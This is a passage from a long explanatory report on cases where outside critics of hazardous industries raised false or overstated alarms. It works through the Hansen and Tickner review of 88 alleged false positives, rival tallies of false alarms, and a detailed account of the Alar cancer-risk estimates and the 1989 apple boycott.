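# When outside critics of hazardous industries were wrong or overcautious

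## What it means for an outside critic to be wrong

Outside critics, whom the press often calls watchdogs, are people and groups that warn about an industry's hazards without working for the industry or its regulator. Environmental and consumer organisations are familiar examples, but the term also includes university scientists who publish an unwelcome finding and residents who object to a plant near their homes. Critics publish reports, brief journalists, sue companies and agencies, and speak at the hearings where a regulator decides whether to license a project. A citizens' group or state admitted to such a hearing to contest the application is called an intervenor. Critics have few powers of their own, so any restriction that follows comes from a government, a judge, a supermarket chain, or shoppers who stop buying.

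The better-known failure in this field is the missed warning, where someone points out a real danger but nobody acts in time. Asbestos and leaded petrol are standard examples. Critics can also overstate a danger, and four disputes show the range. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, warned that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give some children cancer. From the late 1960s US citizens' groups opposed nuclear power plants in licensing hearings and in court. From the 1990s Greenpeace and other organisations campaigned against genetically modified crops, which European governments restricted. Around 2000 and again in 2008 a handful of private citizens asked judges to halt particle colliders, machines that smash subatomic particles together, arguing that a collision might destroy the Earth.

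Whether the critics were wrong is itself in dispute for several of these cases, partly because the disputants mean different things by "wrong".

### Four kinds of error

The simplest way for a critic to be wrong is to warn of a harm that the product or activity cannot cause. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies later found no association, as Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review of 88 alleged overreactions. No government restricted the vaccine, but vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell for a time, so an alarm can do harm even when it leads to no regulation.

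An overstated risk differs from an absent hazard because the harm is possible, but it affects fewer people than the critic said or occurs only at higher doses. Much of the argument over Alar concerns this kind of error. The term "false alarm" covers both absent hazards and overstated risks, provided that later evidence shows the danger to be far smaller than the critic said.

A critic can be right about a hazard and still propose the wrong remedy. A restriction is overcautious if its costs exceed the harm it could reasonably have been expected to prevent. One possible example is the ban on nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, that the United States considered in the late 1970s. Scientists had found that nitrites react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are known carcinogens. But nitrites also suppress the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, and no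 single substitute did everything nitrites did. Regulators therefore rejected a ban. They instead required less nitrite and an additive that blocks the formation of nitrosamines, and within a year of the start of a monitoring programme nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines. It is a mistake to cite nitrites as a baseless scare, because the objection was to the ban and not to the warning.

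A warning can be reasonable on the evidence of its day and later prove false. In 1977 the US government required a cancer label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism behind those cancers does not operate in humans. Hansen and Tickner count saccharin as a regulatory false positive, meaning that a government acted on a suspected risk and later evidence shows, with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more), that the risk did not exist. They also defend the label, since nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat result would not apply to humans.

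One case can belong under two of these headings, as saccharin does, but they are still worth separating because each requires different evidence. Toxicologists and epidemiologists can establish that a hazard is absent. Showing that a critic overstated a risk also requires knowing how much of the substance people took in. To judge whether a remedy cost too much, economists have to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. Deciding whether a warning was reasonable when the critic gave it requires checking documents from the time.

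### Hazard and risk

Much overstatement comes from treating a hazard as a risk. In the European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk*, a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with it is a risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, makes the same distinction for chemicals. IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. The agency's classifications deal only with hazards, but the title of the series referred to "carcinogenic risks" for decades, until IARC changed the word to "hazards" in 2019.

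The sweetener aspartame shows how much assessments of hazard and risk can differ. IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (July 2023) presented one of each. IARC classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", the third of its four levels, on limited evidence about one type of liver cancer. JECFA, the joint committee on food additives of two United Nations agencies, considered how much people actually consume and kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 2,800 milligrams a day, or about 9 to 14 cans of diet drink. The two findings are compatible because the IARC level reflects how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer at all, not how many people will fall ill.

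Hazard findings can be useful before anyone has worked out the risk. IARC names hazards even where the risk looks low, because exposure may be slight but very widespread, and because in many populations nobody has measured it. A critic who reports the hazard without mentioning the dose misleads the public, as does a manufacturer who calls a product safe when nobody knows the dose.

### When it pays to act on an uncertain warning

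Critics usually speak before the evidence is complete, so the practical question is how likely a danger must be before a precaution is worth its price. The standard answer multiplies three numbers and compares the product with a fourth:

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of the harm that the measure prevents > cost of the measure

If the left side is larger, acting is the better choice. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known legal version of this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The barge *Anna C* had broken loose in New York harbour in January 1944 and sunk with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, who could have called for help, had been away since the previous afternoon. Hand held that an owner must take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury.

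Biologists have arrived at the same inequality. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses it in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) to explain why panic, pain and fever so often occur when nothing much is wrong. Suppose fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to 10,000. If flight gives complete protection, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 in 100. An animal that ran from noises at that threshold would run needlessly 99 times in 100 and would still be following the best available policy.

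Suppose a warning has a 5 per cent chance of being true. The harm would be $50 million, and a measure that costs $1 million would prevent all of it. The expected harm is 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, which is more than the measure costs, so the measure is justified. If society acts on 20 such warnings, it spends $20 million and on average prevents one harm of $50 million. That is a net gain of $30 million, even though 19 of the 20 warnings were false.

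The answer is sensitive to the details of the measure, as three variations show.

| Measure against a 5% chance of a harm of 50 | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Average result over 20 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, prevents all the harm | 2.5 | 1 | gain of 30 |
| Costs 5, prevents all the harm | 2.5 | 5 | loss of 50 |
| Costs 1, prevents 30% of the harm | 0.75 | 1 | loss of 5 |
| Costs 1, prevents all the harm, but brings a 4% chance of a new harm of 50 | 2.5 | 3 | loss of 10 |

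The danger and the critic's estimate of it are the same in every row. At a cost of 1, the measure is worth taking if the probability is at least 2 per cent. At a cost of 5, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, so a 5 per cent warning no longer justifies the measure.

The last row is a risk-risk trade-off, in which a measure against one danger creates or increases another. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (1998) compares such effects to the injuries that medical treatment causes. One of his examples is the airbag. According to US government figures, by early 1997 driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. An airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat could protect both groups,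 so a trade-off is often a reason to choose a different measure and only sometimes a reason to take none.

Claims about trade-offs need the same scrutiny as claims about hazards. Wiener thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm, and concedes that people exaggerate some of the alleged side effects. For example, workers who clean up toxic waste sites have accidents, but the cleanup adds to their risk only to the extent that the work is more dangerous than the jobs they would otherwise have held.

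### Evidence then and evidence now

A false alarm therefore does not prove that a decision was bad. The decision has to be judged by what people knew, or could have found out, when they made it.

The US swine flu programme of 1976 is a good test, although the alarm came from government scientists rather than outside critics. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the strain behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and as far as experts knew, a major epidemic had followed every new flu strain. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. No pandemic came, and after about 40 million vaccinations officials suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease that was more common among the vaccinated.

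Hansen and Tickner cite costs to the US economy of $7 billion for the 1957 pandemic and $3.9 billion for the 1968 pandemic. On those figures, spending $135 million on a fully protective vaccine would have been worthwhile if the chance of another such pandemic was above roughly 2 to 3.5 per cent. Lawsuits raised the final bill to about $225 million, which moves the threshold to between 3 and 6 per cent. If the vaccine prevented only half the damage, these thresholds would double, and the calculation does not count the people the vaccine injured. The thresholds are still low, and Hansen and Tickner make a fair case that the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

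The decision-makers also set aside some of the evidence available at the time. British researchers had infected six volunteers, seen only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. One member of the government's vaccine committee proposed producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer signal. The head of the Center for Disease Control replied that distribution would then take too long. This was a serious concern, since the 1957 outbreak had spread faster than the vaccine, but the committee never properly debated it. Among the few who objected in public was the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Health Research Group, an outside critic that on this occasion thought others were too alarmist. So the programme may well have been a sound bet, but the decision-makers may also have neglected the cheaper option of stockpiling the vaccine.

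### Why the defence has limits

In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short story published online, villagers respond to a boy's warning, find no wolf and call him an alarmist, although he had claimed only a small chance of one. He has a point, but if every critic could use this defence, no warning could ever count as a mistake. The defence also does not cover several things.

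A critic who said harm was certain was wrong if none occurred. On a night without wolves, "There is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf" can be a good estimate, but "There is a wolf" is false, even if running out was the right thing to do. Uncertainty is often lost when findings are reported. A 13-country study of mobile phones and brain tumours reported "suggestions of an increased risk", along with errors that ruled out a causal conclusion. One British news outlet reported that there was no proof of a cancer risk, and another that half an hour of calls a day increased it.

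It also does not cover a number that nobody can support. The villagers learn almost nothing about the boy's 5 per cent from a single quiet night, and if he were right, even 20 quiet nights in a row would happen more than a third of the time. The chance of 60 in a row would be below 5 per cent, so after a run that long they have good reason to doubt him. Many industrial warnings cannot be checked this way, because they concern one technology and one possible disaster. That makes the rule easy to abuse, since anyone who claims a large enough harm can justify almost any measure with a probability too small to test.

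Supporters of precaution reply that demanding a probability is unfair to people who warn about new technologies. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and from ignorance, where even the type of harm is unknown. The hole in the ozone layer was a surprise of the third kind. The reply has merit, but benefits must still be weighed against costs, as the agency's own definition of the precautionary principle requires. One way to do this is to calculate how likely the danger would have to be for a measure's benefits to exceed its costs, then ask whether anyone can credibly put the chance below that.

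A more burdensome remedy needs stronger evidence. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whom the European Environment Agency cites, made this argument in 1965. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since little harm would follow if the suspicion were mistaken, and he would replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fuel they like to burn at home. The same study may therefore justify one critic's call for a warning label but not another's call for a ban.

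The worked example also treats each alarm as a separate bet, but real audiences remember the last false alarm and may respond less to the next warning, which is called the cry-wolf effect. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) rebuilt the weather forecaster's version of the decision rule so that the share of people who comply depends on the rate of false alarms. In such a model, the forecaster has to consider the storm, the cost of shelter, and the fact that a needless warning today lowers the number of people who take shelter tomorrow.

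## How often alarms about industrial hazards have proved false

Opponents of strict regulation have published long lists of supposed scares to argue that most alarms prove false, which would give regulators good reason to discount new ones. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked 88 alleged false alarms against the scientific literature and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. Hansen and Tickner presented the same results again in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

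The agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, dealt only with missed warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precaution that proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged.

### The review of 88 cases

A regulatory false positive requires both government action and strong later evidence that the risk did not exist. A ban or a warning label counts as action, but a decision to study the matter further does not. Hansen and Tickner took their "high confidence" threshold for the evidence from a scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to grade scientific knowledge.

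They found their cases by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", following up references, and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books supplied most of the material. One of them, a 1998 list of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health, is the source, alone or with others, for 28 of the 88 cases.

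For each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and only then for individual journal articles. They tended to accept a case as a false positive if the experts agreed that there was no danger. They usually rejected cases on which experts disagreed, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

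| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, radon in houses, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, fluoridated water |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Alar, nitrites in meat |
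| Authentic false positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

### The four authentic cases

Government officials raised at least two of the four alarms. One led to the 1976 swine flu programme. The other concerned Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that had done great damage in the United States in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and decided in 1971 that the country should plant more corn. The blight returned but was much milder, probably because the weather had changed. Neither case involves a hazard created by an industry, and extra planting hardly counts as a regulation.

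The saccharin alarm came from laboratory scientists.

Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill bacteria and insects in food and delay ripening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the process for canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew permission in 1968 after a review of the research found harm in animals fed irradiated food, including fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. In 1981 a World Health Organization review concluded that food irradiated at doses below 10 kilograys was safe to eat.

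Hansen and Tickner consider the 1968 decision reasonable, because the animal results were worrying and the process needed more study. They think the mistake was failing to accept food irradiation once evidence of its safety had built up. They limit this verdict to people who eat irradiated food, since they could not rule out risks to workers at irradiation plants.

The US consumer group Public Citizen and others argued that irradiation creates carcinogenic compounds in food, and many observers blame consumer resistance for how little food companies have used it. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs, and that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Cleaner farms and factories might have prevented some of the same illness, so the loss from rejecting irradiation is probably smaller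 than these figures suggest.

No campaign group appears to have started any of the four alarms, so the review mainly measures how often regulators were wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how often their critics were wrong.

### How well the count holds up

The most obvious gap is harm that occurs without any regulation. Hansen and Tickner excluded eleven cases because no government acted, and some of these are false alarms in the ordinary sense, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. They acknowledge that a scare can change what people buy, or lead a company to abandon a product for fear of lawsuits. Leaving out such effects is fair in a study of government precaution, but outside critics often work through shoppers, newspapers and courts.

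The false-positive category also leaves out exaggeration, because a case counts only if the risk was absent. A critic could overstate a danger tenfold and the case would still come under "real risk". With acid rain, for instance, a 1996 US government assessment found damage to some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. It found no known harm to most forest ecosystems, but warned that damage might spread if pollution did not fall. Hansen and Tickner reasonably conclude that acid rain was a real risk, but that classification does not show whether campaigners in the 1980s described its size correctly.

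Hansen and Tickner are less convincing on nuclear power. Several authors had argued that fear of accidents and radiation did not justify the halt in US reactor building. Hansen and Tickner reply that this defines the risk too narrowly, because it ignores radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. They also point out that by late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants. Waste is a risk. But high costs, though a reason for a utility not to build a reactor, don't show whether opponents exaggerated the chance or consequences of an accident.

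The review classifies Alar and nitrites as risk-risk trade-offs, which does not establish how accurate the original warning about Alar was. It lists genetically modified organisms as undecided, along with the claim that maize engineered to produce its own insecticide harms monarch butterflies. It does not cover particle colliders. The review therefore does not settle any of the four disputes that opened this report.

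The largest problem is the burden of proof. With a threshold of 67 per cent, a danger that scientists think is slightly more likely to be imaginary than real is classed as undecided. Proof of safety is also hard to obtain, so a category that requires it will always have few members. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for agents that are probably not carcinogenic to humans.

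The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on the undecided cases. The review set 24 cases apart for other reasons, and the remaining 64 comprise 28 real risks, 4 false positives and 32 undecided cases. The share of false alarms among the 64 would be about 6 per cent if every undecided danger turned out to be real, and about 56 per cent if every one turned out to be imaginary. Neither extreme is plausible, but the review provides no way to estimate where the true figure lies between them.

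Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of an empirical test but objected that the criteria for the "real risk" group classed uncertain risks as real. Cox argued that the reviewers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. They had also taken assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the risks of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, were real. If Cox is right, some of the 28 may be false positives. Hansen and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal.

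Hansen and Tickner later conceded that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but stood by the main finding. They conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced", and they suspect that some industry groups spread claims of over-regulation deliberately. These views matter in a study with this many judgement calls, although they do not make the count wrong. They matter more because the 2013 chapter explains only a few of its 88 classifications and refers readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis for the rest.

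Even an accurate count of imaginary risks would miss overcaution against real ones, because a rule could address a real risk and still waste a great deal of money. Economists often judge a regulation by its cost per life saved. On that measure, the economist W. Kip Viscusi finds that restrictive laws have often led US agencies to adopt rules with an "inordinately high" cost.

### Two rival tallies

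In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur started from alarms rather than from accusations that an alarm was false. He used cases that the researcher Edward Lawless collected in the 1970s. Lawless's team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and chose 45 for detailed study. The team wanted a representative set but had no strict rules for choosing one, and left out most workplace hazards. Mazur took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and judged them using about 30 years of later evidence.

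He found 18 of the 31 alarms valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent, according to a review in Resources, the magazine of the institute that published the book. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, which they were not, the margin of error would run from about 26 to 59 per cent.

Mazur also looked for early signs that separate true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity did not predict whether a warning was true, so heavy publicity is a poor reason to dismiss a claim.

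Mazur's best-known exception is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the book that turned many Americans against the pesticide DDT and did much to create the modern environmental movement. Both of his signs would have counted against its warning, because Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and readers still remembered two recent alarms, a true one about the drug thalidomide and a false one about weedkiller on cranberries. Mazur had 31 cases to divide among several types of source, so his signs are better treated as hints than as rules.

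The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was far more critical of the alarmists in *But is it true?* (1995), which covers subjects including cranberries, saccharin, DDT, asbestos, Alar, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. According to the *New York Times Book Review*, he found that, apart from ozone depletion, claims of imminent catastrophe were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". Much of his difference with the European reviewers is over how to treat unproven claims. Wildavsky held a lack of proof against the person who raised the alarm, while Hansen and Tickner hold it against the person who calls the alarm false. He ended by rejecting the precautionary principle, so he was no more neutral than they are.

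Some of his verdicts have also held up better than others. Hansen and Tickner cite him for seven entries, of which they class five as real risks, including global warming, and none as a false positive. They also class none of the seven entries for which they cite Mazur as a false positive. Because their criteria differ from Mazur's, they consider the cranberry scare of 1959 an open question, while he counts it as a false alarm.

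### Whether any base rate survives

Somebody had already called each of the 88 cases a false alarm, and only 4 of those accusations passed a strict test. That rate, about one in 20, is a good reason to distrust lists of scares. It does not give the base rate, the share of all warnings that are false, because most warnings, true or false, never appeared on such a list.

Mazur's 42 per cent comes closer, since he began with warnings. It covers alarms that became public controversies in the mid-twentieth century, mainly in the United States. Selecting for controversy probably skews the sample, because it may leave out both hazards that everyone accepted and baseless rumours that never reached a newspaper. The figure also combines warnings from scientists, officials and citizens' groups, so it is not an error rate for outside critics.

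A tally of critics' successes is biased in their favor. *Public Responses to Technological Risks* (Freudenburg and Pastor, 1992) cites a survey of communities contaminated by toxic waste. In 19 of them, residents had alerted officials to the problem rather than the reverse. This is good evidence that residents sometimes notice a danger first, but the survey covered contaminated communities, so it could not include false alarms.

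The evidence best supports the view that false alarms are to be expected, but that enough warnings prove true to be taken seriously. How much the exact rate matters depends on the cost of the remedy. If a measure would entirely prevent a harm of $50 million, as in the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance that the warning is true justifies spending up to $2.5 million. At 58 per cent, the share of true warnings in Mazur's set, the limit rises to $29 million. A measure that costs $1 million is justified at either rate, but deciding whether to spend $10 million requires better evidence about the particular danger than these tallies can supply.

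## How the cancer risk from Alar was estimated and what the alarm cost

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a growth regulator that American farmers began spraying on apple trees in 1968. It kept ripe fruit on the branch longer, giving pickers more time, and made apples redder and firmer. It also stayed in the flesh of the apple, so washing or peeling did not remove it. On 26 February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* called it "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". Apple growers later challenged that statement in the Ninth Circuit case *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995). On 27 February the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) published the study behind the programme, *Intolerable Risk* (1989), which covered 23 farm chemicals that children consume in their first six years.

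Nobody had found extra cancers among people who ate treated apples. NRDC and the government both used animal experiments to calculate the risk, and they got very different answers.

### From a mouse's dose to a child's risk

Daminozide was less of a worry than unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine (UDMH), a chemical it breaks down into. Some of the breakdown happens when manufacturers heat apples to make juice and sauce, and some happens in the body. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which licenses pesticides, published its final assessment in the Federal Register (1992), the government's official journal. The EPA estimated from a study of miniature pigs that about 1 per cent of the daminozide an animal swallows turns into UDMH.

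The next step was to find out how readily UDMH causes tumours. A risk of 50 in a million is too small to observe in a laboratory, since it would cause an average of 0.0025 extra tumours in a group of 50 mice, so toxicologists give the animals far more than any person would consume. Uniroyal, Alar's manufacturer, submitted tests in which mice drank water containing UDMH for two years. At 40 parts per million, male mice took in 7.34 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. In *Daminozide*, a 1991 review for two United Nations agencies, Caroldi reports that 67 per cent of these males had tumours of the blood vessels in the liver by the end, compared with 9 per cent of untreated males.

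A regulator then has to use the result at 7.34 milligrams per kilogram a day to estimate the risk from the trace in a child's diet. The simplest method is to draw a straight line from the mouse result down to zero extra tumours at zero dose. Here the extra tumours come to 58 percentage points, so the slope is 0.58 ÷ 7.34, or about 0.08 for each milligram per kilogram a day. Toxicologists call this slope the potency.

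The EPA used a more elaborate method, counting only malignant blood-vessel tumours (in any organ), pooling two mouse studies, and accounting for when the tumours appeared. Regulators at the time also usually assumed that a given dose per kilogram does more harm to a person than to a mouse. The agency's final potency estimate was 0.46, about six times the slope of the simple line. Data from female mice gave an estimate of 0.31, but the agency chose the higher figure out of caution.

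The last step is a multiplication:

potency × average daily dose over a lifetime = added lifetime risk of cancer

A person who took in 0.0001 milligrams of UDMH per kilogram every day for life would have an added risk of 0.46 × 0.0001 = 0.000046, or 46 in a million. If the exposure lasted only the first six years of a 70-year life, the lifetime average would fall to 6/70 of that dose and the added risk to about 4 in a million.

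The dose in this example is about 73,000 times smaller than what the male mice drank, and no experiment has tested whether the line holds between those doses. If the body can repair the damage from small doses, the true risk could be much lower, or zero. It could also be higher. Perera and Boffetta (1988) pointed out that a widely accepted model for extrapolating from high doses to low ones, usually considered cautious, assumes that everybody is equally susceptible and that chemicals do not interact.

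### Why the estimates differed

In January 1989 the EPA calculated from interim results that UDMH in food would cause 49 cancers per million people over a lifetime of exposure. Its press statement of 1 February gave the figure as 45. Both were far above the 1 in a million that the agency treated as negligible. *The Great Apple Scare* (Kucewicz, 2009) lists these figures alongside those of NRDC and California's agriculture department. Its publisher, the American Council on Science and Health, also compiled the 1998 list of "unfounded health scares", so Kucewicz is not neutral, but the estimates are not in dispute.

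| Source of the estimate | Whose risk | Added cancers per million |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC | Preschool children who ate a lot of apple products | 910 |
| NRDC | Average preschool children | 240 |
| EPA, early 1989 | General population, exposed for life | 45 to 49 |
| California, worst case | General population | 2.6 |
| California, probable risk | General population | 0.0000035 |

The best-known number from the broadcast, one child in 4,000, was the estimated cancer risk from eight pesticides, not Alar alone. The Ninth Circuit quotes it as the risk "just from these eight pesticides", and NRDC's case counts agree. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face ‘Intolerable Risk’ From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989), NRDC expected 5,500 to 6,200 cancers from all eight chemicals among children then under six. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, a defence of the campaigners, gives 4,700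 to 6,000 from UDMH alone, among 22 million children. On that population, the first range is a risk of between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 3,500, and the UDMH range is between 1 in 4,700 and 1 in 3,700. UDMH therefore accounted for most of the estimated risk, and applying the one-in-4,000 figure to Alar alone changes little.

Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, traced the gap between NRDC's and the EPA's risk estimates to three assumptions, which Kucewicz summarises. The most important was potency. NRDC used a value ten times higher than the one in the EPA's studies, taken from experiments that the cancer researcher Bela Toth had published in the 1970s. When the EPA moved towards a ban in 1985, its scientific advisory panel objected that the existing animal data, including Toth's, could not support a numerical estimate, and the agency ordered new studies instead. In 1989 John Moore,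 then the EPA's acting head, accused NRDC of relying on data that peer reviewers had rejected.

NRDC also assumed that exposure early in life is more dangerous, because a damaged cell in a small child has longer to multiply. The EPA's model did not account for age at exposure. NRDC's reasoning applies best to chemicals that damage DNA, and Kucewicz insists that UDMH is not one of them. But in 1992 the EPA was still concerned that UDMH could turn into a known mutagen in the stomach, although EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993) acknowledged that nobody had shown either UDMH or daminozide to cause mutations.

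NRDC had the better argument about diet, although its sample was smaller. It used a 1985–86 government survey of about 2,000 people, while the EPA used an earlier survey of about 30,000. The newer survey suggested that fruit and vegetable consumption had risen by 30 per cent since the earlier one. NRDC also calculated children's intake separately, whereas the EPA's cancer estimate was an average for the whole population. Small children eat and drink far more apple sauce and juice for their weight than adults do. In 1993 a National Academy of Sciences committee supported NRDC's general point that children need separate treatment. It found that children's sensitivity to pesticides usually differs from adults' by less than a factor of about ten.

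A rough calculation suggests that Moore's complaint that NRDC's estimates were up to 100 times higher than the EPA's was closer to the truth than HuffPost allows. HuffPost treats the complaint as bad arithmetic and calls the two estimates "remarkably similar", because 250 per million is only about five times 45. But the two figures cover different periods. The EPA's is for a lifetime of eating apples, while NRDC counted only the cancers that would result from what children ate before the age of six. Spread evenly over 70 years, the EPA's 45 per million comes to about 4 per million for six years, and NRDC's 240 is about 60 times that. The difference in potency estimates explains a factor of ten, and children's diet and the early-life assumption would account for the remaining factor of six.

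California's officials used the EPA's older diet survey and the newer animal studies, added a smaller safety factor for children than NRDC had, and gave weight to experiments in which Alar had caused no cancer. Their probable estimate was about 13 million times lower than the EPA's. The two agencies shared much of their evidence, so the gap mostly reflects their different assumptions.

### Whether the mice received too much

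Uniroyal's main objection concerned the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the largest amount that animals can take without serious poisoning. Above that dose, a chemical may injure tissue so badly that the injury itself causes tumours, which a small dose would never do. The biochemist Bruce Ames thought that very high doses might help explain why about half of all chemicals tested, including natural ones, appeared to be possible carcinogens. On the other side, David Rall, the founding director of the US National Toxicology Program, put his name to EWG's *Pesticide Industry Propaganda*, a campaigners' pamphlet that defends animal tests as valid predictors of human cancer.

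In the high-dose study, 76 per cent of male mice given UDMH at 40 parts per million and 98 per cent of those given 80 had died by the end of the two years, compared with 70 per cent of untreated males. Among females, 92 per cent died at each dose, compared with 58 per cent of those not given UDMH. Caroldi describes widespread liver damage and concludes that both doses probably exceeded the maximum tolerated dose. The American Council on Science and Health puts them at four to eight times that maximum, and at 133,000 to 266,000 times the highest estimate of a preschooler's intake. The comparison with a child's intake matters less, because almost any animal test for a small risk has to use doses far above what people consume.

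The EPA replied that the mice had died because their tumours ruptured, so the deaths did not show that the dose was too high. It had asked for doses of 40 and 80 parts per million because it doubted that 10 or 20 would test the animals properly. It also argued that the low-dose and high-dose studies together showed tumours increasing with dose.

The results at lower doses partly support both sides. At 20 parts per million, 20 of 49 female mice had benign lung tumours and 7 had malignant ones, compared with 5 and 1 of 49 untreated females. Male mice had no such increase at up to 10 parts per million. In rats, 10 per cent of females on 50 or 100 parts per million developed liver tumours and no untreated females did. The rats had few other ill effects, so Caroldi considered this strong evidence that UDMH causes cancer in female rats. UDMH is therefore an animal carcinogen even if the doses in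 the high-dose mouse study were too high. The estimate of its potency is less certain because it depends on blood-vessel tumours, for which the clearest evidence comes from the high-dose study.

Expert bodies drew different conclusions from this evidence. A British committee decided in 1989 that existing exposures posed no risk to adults or children. The United Nations reviewers kept their acceptable daily intake for daminozide at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, provided that the daminozide contained less than 30 parts per million of UDMH. Setting an acceptable intake assumes that a low enough dose is harmless, whereas the straight-line method assumes that any dose carries some risk. The EPA classed both chemicals as probable human carcinogens, which is a judgement about whether they can cause cancer, not about how large the risk is.

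### Restrictions before the broadcast

Regulators and food companies had already begun to limit the use of Alar by 1989. After its panel's objection, the EPA cut the rate at which farmers could spray apples, advised them not to spray fruit intended for processing, and lowered the legal residue limit from 30 to 20 parts per million. By 1986, according to NRDC's *All About Alar*, Gerber had stopped accepting treated apples for baby food and Mott's for juice. Several supermarket chains also promised to refuse treated apples. Maine and Massachusetts later banned Alar on apples for baby food.

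In 1988 an independent laboratory found Alar in 30 per cent of the apples on sale at Safeway, even though Safeway was one of the chains that had pledged to stop stocking apples treated with it.

On 1 February 1989 the EPA announced that it would speed up a ban, but it kept the existing residue limit for another 18 months. It estimated that the delay would cause cancer in fewer than one person per million. Environmentalists accused the agency of moving too slowly. NRDC had already sued to force a ban, lost in the lower courts on a question of jurisdiction, and appealed to the Supreme Court.

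### The broadcast and the boycott

NRDC had hired a public relations firm, Fenton Communications, which gave *60 Minutes* the exclusive. About 40 million people watched the segment, which showed an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Press conferences followed in 13 cities, and the actress Meryl Streep launched a campaign group called Mothers and Others for Pesticide Limits. David Fenton later wrote in a memo that the aim was to repeat the message until average consumers "could not avoid hearing it".

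NRDC's own advice was more measured. Its scientist Lawrie Mott told the Los Angeles Times that the report was not meant to scare parents away from fruit and vegetables, and that avoiding apples alone would not protect children adequately. But viewers had seen a programme about apples, and many parents stopped buying them, while schools took them off lunch menus. A publicist for one apple-juice manufacturer complained to Holmes (1989) of having expected an attack on the EPA that would mention apples only in passing.

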